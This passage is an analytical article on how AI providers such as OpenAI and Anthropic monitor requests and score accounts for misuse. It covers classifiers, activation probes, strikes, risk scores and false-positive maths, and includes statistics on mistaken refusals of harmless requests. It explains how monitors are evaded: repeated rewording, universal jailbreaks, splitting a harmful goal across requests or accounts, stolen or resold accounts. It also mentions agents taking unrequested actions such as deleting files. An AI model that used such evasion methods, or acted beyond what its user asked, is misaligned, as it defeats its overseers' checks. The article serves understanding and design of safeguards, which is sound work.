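# How AI providers score requests and users for misuse

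## Requests, accounts and people as units of monitoring

Companies that offer AI models to the public, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), monitor their use for fraud, cyberattacks, work on weapons and other breaches of their usage policies. Much of this monitoring is done by classifiers, models trained to sort text into categories, which check prompts and answers in real time. The companies also keep records, which let them review an account's activity over days or weeks. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how a classifier can steer or stop a single response, and how staff investigate patterns of violations and may warn the account holder or close the account.

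Adding up a user's requests in this way raises the questions of when the total becomes a judgement of the person and what the provider gains by it.

### The tester and the criminal

A company hires a security tester to break into its web server. The tester gives an AI coding agent the server's address and asks it to find a flaw that would let an outsider in, and to write code proving the flaw is real. A criminal who wants the company's customer records sends the same request, word for word.

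A monitor that processes only the request has to treat both senders alike. Work of this sort is *dual use*, meaning it serves legitimate and harmful purposes equally well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model, divides security requests into three categories. Low-risk dual use covers legitimate or educational work that could plausibly help an attacker. High-risk dual use covers complex exploitation, large-scale scanning and automated hunting for flaws, as long as nobody steals or destroys anything. Harmful actions include stealing credentials and running malware on other people's systems.

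The tester's request probably belongs in the high-risk category. It would be harmful only if the sender lacked permission, which is a contract with the server's owner that exists outside the conversation. Mentioning a contract in the prompt doesn't prove that there is one, because the criminal can invent it.

So the provider has to pick one answer for both. In mid-2026 Anthropic blocked high-risk dual use by default on two of its model families, along with uses with almost no defensive purpose, such as writing ransomware. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes hitting such a block in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and getting approval for dual-use work a few days after registering with the company's verification programme.

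The provider can learn more from the account's past month. Providers keep records for roughly that long. OpenAI, for example, holds abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, and these may include prompts, responses and classifier outputs. Suppose the tester's month shows similar probing of five clients' servers, each time followed by a written report and suggested repairs. The criminal's month shows a phishing email, a question about selling card numbers, and two hundred slight rewordings of one request the model had refused. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this repeated rewording, called "best-of-N jailbreaking", as an example of an attack visible only across many requests.

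The two are easy to tell apart when their activity over the month looks like this. But if the criminal opened the account yesterday, or wrote the phishing email from another account, the month's activity looks empty or even professional. The tester's activity is full of flagged requests because the job is to produce them.

Under zero-data-retention agreements with some business customers, providers discard prompts and responses after processing them, so they have no past month of activity to review. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* says its existing safety systems for such customers evaluate each interaction individually. It also previews a system meant to find patterns across related interactions without letting OpenAI's staff read them. In June 2026, Anthropic instead required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even from customers with zero-retention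 terms, though it has since exempted some of them.

Verifying a user's identity lets a provider consider facts from outside the conversation. Both companies run *trusted access* programmes, which give vetted users capabilities that the provider restricts for everyone else. Applicants to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* supply details of their organisation and describe their security work. Anthropic also considers the legal environment the organisation operates in and who the work is ultimately for, and is more cautious when the customers are mainly military, intelligence or police agencies.

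The type of access matters a great deal for the tester, who is asking for something close to a proof-of-concept exploit. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026, completed 2.4% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a form of access for vetted defenders.

Verification can also leave honest people without the access they need. Anthropic places authorised penetration testing in a tier named Red Team Access, which it grants only to organisations. A self-employed tester who proves their identity therefore still qualifies only for the tier below. A consultancy with Red Team Access needs a further approval before its staff may use the model on a client's systems.

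Verifying a person's identity also doesn't establish what they are doing today. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes stolen accounts and work outside the approved scope as risks among trusted users, and both companies still monitor the people they have vetted.

### Four units of monitoring

*Request-level scoring* judges one prompt, response or tool call (an action the model takes through other software), together with the conversation so far, and ignores the user's wider history. Some writers call it event-level scoring. *Account-level scoring* combines signals from many requests by one account into a record, a tier or a number that affects how the provider treats the account. The record may consist of *strikes*, violations that count towards a later penalty. *Person-level scoring* ties such a record to a human being, through a verified identity or links between accounts. *Cross-account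 monitoring* looks for related activity spread over several accounts, whether or not each account has its own score.

A provider can run all four at once, and one can lead to another. For example, under OpenAI's rules of February 2026, if an account frequently used high-risk security functions, the person using it had to verify their identity to keep access to them.

The argument for monitoring more than single requests is that serious misuse rarely fits inside one. OpenAI concluded from its threat modelling that it should assess advanced cyber risk by operation or campaign, and it warns in the Astra card that an attacker can split the work into individually allowed pieces across sessions, accounts and products. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* uses the same argument to justify storing data long enough to correlate it across time and accounts. Both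 companies have an interest in this conclusion because it justifies keeping more data, but the argument is still sound. If every step is permissible, a request-level monitor can't flag any of them without also flagging legitimate testers who send the same requests.

The companies' terms blur the distinction between accounts and people. OpenAI uses the heading "actor-level enforcement" for a system that tracks risk "for each account". In a 2026 study of misuse, Anthropic summarised the activity of each account and then gave each "actor" a risk score from 0 to 100. An actor is a person, but an account is a set of login details and a billing arrangement, and the mismatch between accounts and people is common enough to matter.

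### Why an account is not a person

Families and small teams share logins. If the tester's colleague uses the same account to write malware for fun, the tester inherits the record.

Thieves can take over an account by copying its session token, a piece of data that the service issues after login and that stands in for the password on every later request. Gizmodo quotes Jeremy Kirk of the identity company Okta as saying that thieves prize these tokens because they work without the password or the second login check. Anthropic reports that some of the attempted misuse it has seen involved stolen credentials of business customers.

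Other people buy access from resellers. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* describes sellers who exploit free sign-up offers and resell access to Claude and ChatGPT by the account, the request or the token (the unit of text by which providers bill). Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* reports that attackers use disposable email addresses to create false identities on an industrial scale. Okta sells protection against this, so it may overestimate the problem, but sellers advertise the trade openly. An account's history under one holder is therefore weak evidence about the next, and a criminal with a record of misuse can buy an account that has none.

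Theft also gives providers a reason to study an account's history, apart from judging its holder. If an account used for a year to draft contracts is suddenly used to scan servers at night, the most likely explanation may be an intruder. Anthropic plans a system for large businesses that will look for signs of stolen credentials and alert the customer. A provider could treat the same change in behaviour as evidence against the account's owner or as a reason to warn them, depending on who it thinks was using the account.

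The gap is widest where a business holds the account. A company that builds a homework helper on OpenAI's model may have thousands of end users, who all reach OpenAI through the company's account. OpenAI explains in its developer guidance that an organisation that repeatedly hits high risk thresholds gets errors and a warning email, and loses access to the model if the requests continue, usually after seven days. One user's repeated misuse could therefore, in principle, cut off all the company's other users.

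To address this, OpenAI offers the *safety identifier*, a code that a business sends with each request so that OpenAI can tell the business's end users apart. Sending one is optional, and OpenAI recommends using a hash of the username or email address, which is a scrambled version that does not reveal the original. The code lets OpenAI block one end user without blocking the others. However, OpenAI cannot currently unblock an identifier, and it relies on the business to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. A wrongly blocked user who follows the rules may therefore be worse off than someone blocked for real misuse who opens a new account.

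### Measuring a monitor's mistakes

If 100 of 10,000 security-related requests come from people who mean harm, the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are harmful, is 1%. If a monitor flags 90 of those 100 requests, its *recall*, the share of harmful cases it flags, is 90%. If it also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless requests, its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless cases it flags, is 5%. Only 90 of its 585 flags are then correct, so its *precision*, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, is about 15%.

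Although the monitor in this example is fairly good, roughly six of every seven people it flags have done nothing wrong. This happens because the base rate of misuse is low, and no improvement in recall can fix the problem.

OpenAI tested the monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex on deliberately difficult examples and measured a recall of 77.8% and a precision of 37.1% on users' prompts, and 88.8% and 24.1% on the model's responses. The company said it had accepted lower precision to raise recall. These figures do not carry over to ordinary traffic, where cases are easier but harmful ones are presumably much rarer. The monitor was also meant to flag high-risk dual use as well as harmful actions, so flagging a security tester's honest request would have counted as correct. If only criminal use counted as harmful, precision would be no higher than these figures and probably lower.

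The main statistical gain from combining an account's requests is that its history changes the base rate. Suppose that among accounts with several earlier flags, one request in five is harmful. Out of 1,000 requests from such accounts, the same monitor would flag 180 of the 200 harmful ones and 40 of the 800 harmless ones, and precision would rise to 82%.

However, the calculation holds only if the monitor errs as rarely on this group as on everyone else, which is doubtful. The harmless accounts with several earlier flags belong mostly to people like the tester, whose ordinary work triggers the monitor. If it flags half of their harmless requests, it produces 400 false flags alongside the 180 correct ones, and precision drops to 31%. Random errors average out over a longer history, but errors caused by a person's occupation accumulate because the same work keeps triggering them.

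### Three uses of a history

How much any of this matters to the tester depends on what the provider does with the record.

A provider can use a user's record as context for reading a request. A question about getting past a server's login is more worrying if, the day before, the user wrote about taking revenge on the employer who owns the server. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes such a system for suicide, self-harm and violence against others. A model writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and does not use them for general personalisation. In its internal tests of risk that emerged across separate conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of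 suicide and self-harm. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes. In May 2026 OpenAI mentioned cybersecurity only as a possible extension of the system.

A provider can also treat the record as evidence of intent. OpenAI reserves the right to act against dual-use work it would otherwise tolerate when it sees signs of malicious intent or "a pattern of escalation toward harmful outcomes". For cybersecurity, that can include repeated attempts to chain exploits together. Inferring intent this way is reasonable when the user is a criminal but less reliable when the user is a penetration tester, who also escalates by scanning for a flaw, exploiting it and seeing how much further it leads. The claim is at least specific to what someone was trying to do on particular days, so the tester could answer it by producing the contract.

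The third use is as a *standing reputation*, which determines how the provider treats the user's future requests. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model would refuse a broader range of security questions from accounts the company assesses as higher risk, and that monitoring of those accounts would take in more context. Two users can now send the same words and get different answers because of earlier activity on their accounts. Trusted access is also a reputation, but a favourable one that the user applies for and knows about.

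The same flags can feed all of these uses, so the line between them is easy to cross. OpenAI lists several purposes for its monitor's output, including sending risky traffic to a weaker model, tracking signals about each actor and picking out cases for investigation. Adding up requests seems to become a judgement of the person somewhere between the second use, inferring intent, and the third, assigning a reputation. An inference about intent is already about a person, but it is tied to something they did, whereas a reputation applies to whatever they ask next. European data protection law uses the term *profiling* for automated processing of personal data that evaluates aspects of a person, and a standing risk tier is a far more natural candidate for that term than a note that helps a model read one message. A wrong risk tier also does more harm, because it affects all of the tester's security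 work until somebody removes it, while a wrong note may spoil only one answer.

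## Judging one request at a time

A monitor usually flags a single prompt, answer or tool call, and the provider can then count those flags against an account. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, describes separate monitors for inputs and outputs as standard on the most capable models, because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop all misuse.

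### A topic classifier and a reasoning monitor

The monitor that OpenAI built for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 has two stages. It covers the user's prompts, the model's answers and the agent's tool calls.

A small, fast classifier checks whether the text is about cybersecurity, regardless of whether it is harmful. A question about storing passwords safely and a request for ransomware both move on to the next stage, but a request for a lasagne recipe does not. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 90% of security-related content in a sample resembling ordinary traffic. Up to a tenth of such content could therefore skip the next stage, though the worst requests are presumably easier to recognise as security-related than the average one.

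The next stage is a reasoning monitor, a language model that works through a written policy before classifying the content. It assigns the content to a risk category (low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use or harmful action) or to none, and this classification determines whether the user sees the answer.

OpenAI split the work this way partly because a reasoning model is too slow and expensive to run on every message. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes a similar design from Anthropic, points out another advantage. The first stage only passes messages on for a closer check, so its false alarms use computing time but don't refuse anybody. It can therefore flag a much larger share of traffic than if it refused requests itself. Anthropic's two-stage version was about as robust as the company's earlier classifier and needed 5.4 times less computation.

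To test the reasoning monitor, OpenAI collected cases it expected to be hard. Some were successful jailbreaks, meaning prompts written to get past a model's safety measures, that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. Others were close to the line between low-risk and high-risk dual use. Security experts labelled every example by hand. On prompts, the monitor had 77.8% recall and 37.1% precision, so for every 100 prompts it should have flagged, it flagged 78 and wrongly flagged about 132 others. On responses, it had 88.8% recall and 24.1% precision, so for every 100 responses it should have flagged, it flagged 89 and wrongly flagged about 280 others.

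OpenAI lists this limited precision as a remaining risk because false flags create a backlog for human reviewers and can delay the discovery of a real attacker.

Testers also attacked the monitor directly. One group spent 2,151 hours looking for harmful content that the monitor wrongly let through and found 132 confirmed cases. Another group spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests, and found six that worked on every test prompt. These results show that skilled people with enough time could get past this version of the monitor, but they can't be used to calculate a miss rate because OpenAI did not publish how many attempts failed.

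### Changes in GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes the same two stages, now in a common design for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks. For the two larger models, Sol and Terra, OpenAI added classifiers that use the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally to produce each word. If the classifiers indicate that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check runs. It then either blocks the answer or resumes sending it, so a false alarm causes a short pause.

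On a new set of difficult cases, the whole system had a recall of 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. These figures cannot be compared with those for GPT-5.3-Codex, which came from different examples and covered only the reasoning monitor.

OpenAI reported that the cybersecurity safeguards on Sol blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and acknowledged that they could get in the way of harmless users. It gave no precision figures this time, so the tenfold increase is hard to interpret. The safeguards may be stopping more criminals, more security testers, or, most likely, more of both.

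OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the company kept the misuse monitor and added one for misalignment, meaning actions the agent takes that its user never asked for, such as deleting files. This monitor checks the agent's written reasoning and actions while the agent works, and can pause or end the conversation. Its flags concern the model's behaviour, so a provider that counted them against the account would be blaming the user for the agent's mistake.

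The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards switched on. The model and safeguards together refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought they should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But they also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Since nearly everyone who asks about biology in ordinary traffic is harmless, the increase in mistaken refusals would affect many more people than the increase in correct ones.

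### Monitors that use the model's activations

A monitor that works on text is a second language model, and it has to process everything the main model has already processed. An *activation probe* avoids most of this extra computation because it is a small classifier that takes the activations the main model has already computed as its input. Anthropic researchers found in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* that simple probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size, with almost no extra computation. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind now use probes as the first stage of a longer check.

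In November 2026 the AI company Reflection AI published details of a probe for detecting cybersecurity misuse. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* how they trained it on the company's model Beam. For every token, the probe compresses Beam's activations into a short list of numbers, uses them to update a running summary of the conversation, and produces a harm score between 0 and 1. The monitor raises a flag when the score crosses a threshold. The probe has only about 350,000 trainable parameters (adjustable numbers).

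The probe's training data came from real use, outside vendors and automated attacks on models. The researchers had a language model divide each session into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation. A judge model answered a fixed set of policy questions about each chunk and labelled it harmful or harmless, or left it unlabelled if the answers conflicted. The researchers trained the probe on over a million labelled chunks. Because the labels applied to chunks rather than whole sessions, the probe could learn to flag a harmful request and then lower its score when the model refuses.

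The team set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of the harmless sessions in a validation set. On separate test sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of the harmful chunks and flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions. Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that the team used as a text monitor under the same 5% limit, detected 72.7% of the harmful chunks.

The comparison probably makes the probe look better than it is. The same judging procedure labelled the training and test data, so the probe could learn that procedure's particular standards from a million examples. Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one try at each chunk. The researchers also excluded chunks with uncertain labels from the scoring, and a penetration tester's work is likely to produce many of those.

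Results on outside data were more mixed. On isolated security requests, text monitors did better than the probe when false positives had to be rare. At the thresholds from the earlier test, the probe caught 78.7% of harmful requests and flagged 5.7% of harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 75.5% and flagged 2.9%. On 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, the probe wrongly flagged 0.56%, and three text monitors wrongly flagged between 0% and 0.09%. However, the text monitors scored each session as a whole, while the probe scored every token and so had far more chances to flag a session wrongly.

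The probe does better in long agent sessions, where it has to find the harmful part quickly and with little computing power. Running it on an extra graphics processor reduced Beam's output by only 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users. Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Beam by another company's automated attacker. The share of attempts that succeeded without a flag fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker had no chance to adapt to the probe.

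A probe cannot separate the tester from the criminal either, since identical conversations produce essentially the same activations.

### Flagging harm at the right moment

An agent can work for hours on one task, so the timing of a flag matters as well as its accuracy. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (October 2026), Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi tested this on about 6,200 artificial transcripts of agents at work. In some, the user splits a harmful goal into harmless-looking requests within one conversation. In others, the agent encounters a prompt injection, a malicious instruction planted in something like an email. The set also includes harmless sessions and versions in which the agent refuses.

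For each harmful transcript, the researchers marked a window that starts when the agent first commits to something harmful and ends when it carries out the overall goal. A flag raised before the window may interrupt harmless work, and one raised afterward is too late to prevent the harm.

They compared 17 monitor configurations, which differed in how much of the conversation the monitor received and what it had to judge. The table gives results for three of them, all using the same language model, when each may flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts.

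| What the monitor receives and judges | Divided goals flagged | First flag inside the window | Prompt injections flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message; judges the action in it | 78% | 33% | 82% |
| The whole conversation; judges what the tasks add up to | 96% | 17% | Could not meet the 10% limit |
| The whole conversation; judges the agent's current action | 94% | 43% | Over 99% |

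Context from the conversation helps detect goals divided across messages, though judging the current message alone works surprisingly well. Judging the agent's action matters just as much as context. The monitor that judged the tasks did little better than chance at detecting prompt injection, where the user's own request is innocent.

Even the best configuration placed its first flag inside the window in only half of the transcripts with divided goals. Most mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

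The monitors also handled refusals badly. When the agent refused at the first harmful step, monitors that judged its actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of transcripts on most of the models tested. These flags hardly matter if they only block an answer, since the agent has already refused. They matter more if the provider also records them as strikes, because the user then gets a strike for a request the agent refused.

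One language model completed every transcript, and language models also marked where the window opened in those with divided goals. When a different model repeated the marking on 40 transcripts, the two agreed on the exact message 67.5% of the time. The timing percentages are therefore rough, but better labels seem unlikely to turn scores this low into good ones.

### When misuse is rare

These test sets contain far more misuse than real traffic does. In Reflection AI's set, 45% of the sessions included something harmful. By comparison, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would break its harassment policy in about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns. That figure counts bad answers in one category, not malicious requests, but it suggests how rare such events can be.

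Suppose that a provider receives 1,000,000 requests and 100 of them are harmful, a base rate of 0.01%. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful requests and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Precision is 90 divided by 10,089, or about 0.9%, which means that roughly one flag in 112 is correct. The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

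Even a monitor that caught all 100 harmful requests would have a precision of only 1%, because precision here depends almost entirely on the false positive rate. For half of its flags to be correct, the monitor could flag only about 90 harmless requests, or one in 11,000.

Even checking whether a monitor meets that standard is hard. One of the text monitors in Reflection AI's study flagged none of the 3,217 ordinary coding sessions, but Alfano and colleagues calculate that the true rate at which it flags such sessions could still be as high as 0.12%, about thirteen times what the standard allows.

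Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) gives an extreme example from two off-the-shelf detectors built to catch prompt injection and tested on a wider range of attacks. One detected 99.8% of the attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless inputs. The other flagged only 4.2% of harmless inputs but missed all the directly harmful requests.

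Adding a second monitor can help much more than changing the threshold. If another monitor with the same error rates checks the 10,089 flagged requests, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first monitor's, it confirms 81 harmful requests and about 100 harmless ones. Precision rises to 45%, but nine more harmful requests are missed. In practice the mistakes are related, because harmless requests that one monitor flags tend to be flagged by the next. If the second monitor wrongly confirmed 20% of the harmless requests, or about 2,000, precision would be only 4%.

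False flags also accumulate for individual users. At a false positive rate of 1%, someone who sends 100 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are random. This is why Reflection AI limited the share of harmless sessions its probe could flag, not just the share of harmless chunks.

### The case for ignoring the user's history

Whether a precision of 0.9% is acceptable depends on what happens after a flag. If a flag leads to a short pause or a second check, 9,999 mistakes in a million requests are a minor nuisance, but they would be intolerable if each one closed an account. When a provider judges requests one at a time and keeps no score, the user usually loses one answer to a mistake, and later requests aren't affected. If GPT-5.6 blocks a prompt, users of ChatGPT and of OpenAI's coding agent Codex can also retry it on a less capable model. Mistakes are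 more disruptive for someone running an agent, since a single false flag can interrupt hours of work.

This method also judges what somebody is doing now. The tester isn't penalised for a colleague's experiments with malware on a shared login, and the buyer of a second-hand account doesn't benefit from its good record. Two people who send the same conversation get the same treatment, which is fair in one sense, even if the tester still doesn't get the exploit.

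Judging one request at a time also requires little stored data. The monitor needs only the current conversation, and the provider can delete the text after the verdict, so the method suits businesses whose contracts forbid retention. However, some software sends requests to Astra without identifying the conversation they belong to, and OpenAI says its misalignment monitor cannot join these into a complete session. A misuse monitor in the same position would have only fragments to judge.

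### Missing intent and missing context

Better classifiers can't remove the problem of dual use, because they can't verify from the conversation whether the tester has permission. The reasoning monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex does assess the type of work, but even that can be disputed. OpenAI notes that experts using the same categories still disagree about borderline cases.

A monitor without memory will also repeat its mistakes. If it stops the tester's legitimate scan on Monday, it will probably stop the same scan on Tuesday. The lack of memory also helps persistent attackers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, spent about ten hours attacking the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex and developed a jailbreak that worked on about 78% of a set of forbidden requests when allowed up to 200 attempts. Two hundred attempts would stand out in an account's history, but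 a monitor that handles each one separately can't count them.

In OpenAI's threat model for GPT-5.6, a serious cyberattack needs dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker has to get past the safeguards repeatedly. If the monitor flags 80% of harmful steps and its misses are independent, an attacker would complete ten harmful steps without a flag about once in ten million tries.

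However, the misses are not independent when someone uses a universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that works on one step tends to work on the rest. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of its testing of GPT-5.6, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones the institute reported, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

The argument also depends on each step being recognisably harmful, which is not the case when an attacker splits the work into requests that are each permissible. OpenAI called this risk "under-studied" in February 2026. Results from Pramod and colleagues suggest that monitors can often detect the combination when all the requests are in one conversation. If the requests are spread across separate conversations or accounts, a request-level monitor never receives them together.

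## Turning an account's history into a score

A provider that stores its monitor's flags has to decide how much each flag counts and how many an account may collect before the provider treats it differently. Providers publish little about these decisions. OpenAI outlines its process but doesn't give the thresholds. Anthropic has published a scoring method, with results for 832 accounts it had already banned.

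### Strikes and expert review at OpenAI

In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI says it uses strikes to track each account's total risk over time and can send cases to experts for review. When the reasoning monitor flags a Codex session, an automated analysis examines the session in more depth, and staff read some of the high-risk cases. OpenAI also uses the categories the monitor assigns to single requests to help decide which accounts to review first.

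The assessment covers how much real-world harm the account's activity could cause and what the user seems to intend. An account can be worrying on one measure and not the other. The tester's exploits could do great damage if misused, but the tester follows them with reports and proposed repairs, which suggests an honest purpose. Someone who asks for help stealing an ex-partner's password shows obvious bad intent but threatens only one person. OpenAI doesn't explain how it weighs potential harm against intent.

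The card leaves open whether a person must confirm a flag before it becomes a strike. Confirmation matters because nearly two in three of the monitor's flags on difficult prompts were mistakes by the standards of OpenAI's experts.

OpenAI says it has defined risk thresholds for GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risks. An account that reaches one may get a deeper automated review and, in some cases, a manual one. In biology, the warning signs include repeated attempts to get practical help that the policy forbids. In cybersecurity, they include searching for vulnerabilities on a large scale, which some defenders also do as part of their job.

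The thresholds differ between products, and the company expects to keep changing them. It leaves details out of its public cards when they could help attackers, which is a reasonable precaution because a criminal who knew that the third strike triggered a review could stop at two. But the tester also can't find out how close the account is to a review, and outsiders can't calculate how often honest users trigger one.

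A high score can also affect the evidence used to calculate it, because OpenAI monitors higher-risk accounts more widely. That makes sense if the risk assessment is right, but closer monitoring probably also finds more to flag. Two testers doing identical work could therefore collect flags at different rates because one of them happened to be flagged more often in an earlier month. A fair score would have to account for how closely the provider monitored each account.

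### Safety context

OpenAI keeps a different kind of record for conversations about self-harm and violence. The Astra card calls it *safety context*, which OpenAI defines as a safeguard that "brings together safety signals across conversations". It is meant for cases where no single message reveals the user's intent. The signals seem to come from the notes on earlier warning signs that the company introduced in May 2026.

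Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when its model should write a note, how much of the earlier conversation matters, and how long a note should influence ChatGPT's answers. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so the model was apparently better at choosing what to write about than at getting the details right. A wrong detail can do more harm in a note than in an ordinary answer because it can affect several later conversations.

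The tests suggest that history helps most with threats to other people. Safe responses in those cases improved by 16% when the warning signs were all in one long conversation and by 52% when they were spread over several. The tests also differed in other ways. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so it's unclear how many unsafe answers remained. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the notes. This is reassuring for most people, but an average over everyday chats is weak evidence about the few users who have a worrying note on file.

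Safety context preserves more information than a strike count. Three strikes for ransomware and three for misread homework questions produce the same count, but a note records what happened, and the model can ignore it when a request is unrelated. However, the note's effect is hard to predict. The same note might change one answer but not a very similar one, whereas people could work out the effect of a published points system in advance.

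OpenAI seems to be extending this use of history. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the company announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be more cautious with information that could be misused if a user's recent chats showed warning signs of violence. OpenAI is also working to apply those stricter limits to anyone it predicts is under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent.

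### Anthropic's AI Risk Enablement Score

In June 2026 Anthropic published the AI Risk Enablement Score, or ARiES, in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). The score runs from 0 to 100, and a higher score means a more worrying use of AI.

The score is the sum of three components. The *threat profile* describes the person or group behind the account. The *model's contribution* measures how much Claude added to the harm they were asking for. *Impact* covers actual and potential damage. Anthropic calculates the score from activity on its chat website, Claude Code and its API. It combines the output of its safety classifiers with intelligence about known attackers, both public and its own. The total places the account in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

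Security analysts traditionally calculate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact, so if any factor is zero, the risk is zero. This works for judging whether an attack will succeed, since a burglar who can't get into a house can't steal from it. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which cases deserve a defender's attention, and they thought multiplication would hide too much for that purpose.

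They give two examples. In one, a beginner experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread from machine to machine. The beginner means no harm, so a multiplied score would be zero even though dangerous software now exists. In the other, someone with obvious malicious intent uses Claude to build working malware, but investigators have found no victim yet. Multiplication would again give zero, at the stage when a provider most wants to catch the attack.

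Suppose, as an invented example, that each component runs from 0 to 1 and has equal weight. The beginner gets 0 for threat profile, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0.6 for impact. The malware author gets 0.8, 0.7 and 0 on the same components. Multiplying the components gives both users a score of 0, while adding them and rescaling the total to a range of 0 to 100 gives both users 50.

Addition keeps both cases visible, but it also gives an innocent beginner and a criminal the same score. That's fine if analysts only use the score to choose which file to open next, because they will find out where the points came from. The score would be a poor basis for closing accounts automatically. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that it measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will work. It also isn't a probability of guilt, so a score of 50 doesn't mean there is a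 50% chance that the user is a criminal.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues applied the score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched the attack techniques in their summary of each account to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations. The average score was 46.8.

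The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The typical account used Claude for 16 techniques in both periods, so the attackers weren't just trying more things. Guru and colleagues think the main change was that more attackers used Claude for work inside networks they had already broken into. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Improvements in Claude may also explain part of it. One component of the score measures what the model contributed, so the same request could score higher in 2026 than in 2025 because Claude gave a more useful answer.

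Technical skill was a weak guide to risk. Its correlation with the rest of the score was only 0.28, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation there. Removing skill from the score left the six highest-scoring accounts in the same order and barely changed the ranking of the others. The number of techniques an account used was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

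The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to a state-sponsored espionage operation. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts in the low-risk tier did. It scored higher because its operators had built software around Claude Code that ran one stage of an attack after another with little human involvement.

A score that counts how many different suspicious things a user has done can be misleading. A penetration tester works through a long list of techniques on every job, so would look worse on that measure than many criminals.

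The best single marker of a high score was *lateral movement*, or getting from one machine to the next inside a compromised network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it averaged 56.4. But part of this result follows from how the researchers built the score, which gives lateral movement a heavy weight. Penetration testers also move between machines when their contract allows it, and the study can't show whether the marker separates them from criminals.

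The study can't show how often innocent users of any kind would get a high score, because Anthropic had already banned every account in it. Without that rate, we can't tell what share of high scorers would be misusers. Suppose that half of all misusers would score above some threshold, and that one account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser. If one innocent account in 1,000 also scored above the threshold, only about 5% of the high scorers would be misusers. If one in 100,000 did, the figure would be about 83%.

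The 832 accounts aren't a random sample of banned accounts. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and these were probably busier or better investigated than the rest. The weak correlation with skill also may not hold for the general public. Skill might distinguish attackers from ordinary users fairly well and still be useless for ranking attackers.

Anthropic could fill much of this gap by scoring a random sample of ordinary accounts along with the accounts of some security professionals it has already verified. Reviewers could then check the high-scoring accounts without knowing which group each came from.

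Some press coverage overstated the study's scope. One example is Antipov (2026), *От подозрений к реальным цифрам*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab. Its headline said that Anthropic had opened a "digital dossier" on all Claude users, and its subheading said that every action now gets a rating on a risk scale. Neither claim describes the study correctly, because it scored only accounts that Anthropic had banned. The article also gives 832 as the number of accounts blocked over the year, but those 832 were only some of the accounts blocked.

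The study affects ordinary users indirectly, because Anthropic has extended its classifiers and activation probes to detect techniques associated with high scores. The tester may therefore trigger more flags than before, even without an ARiES score.

### Why busy users collect more flags

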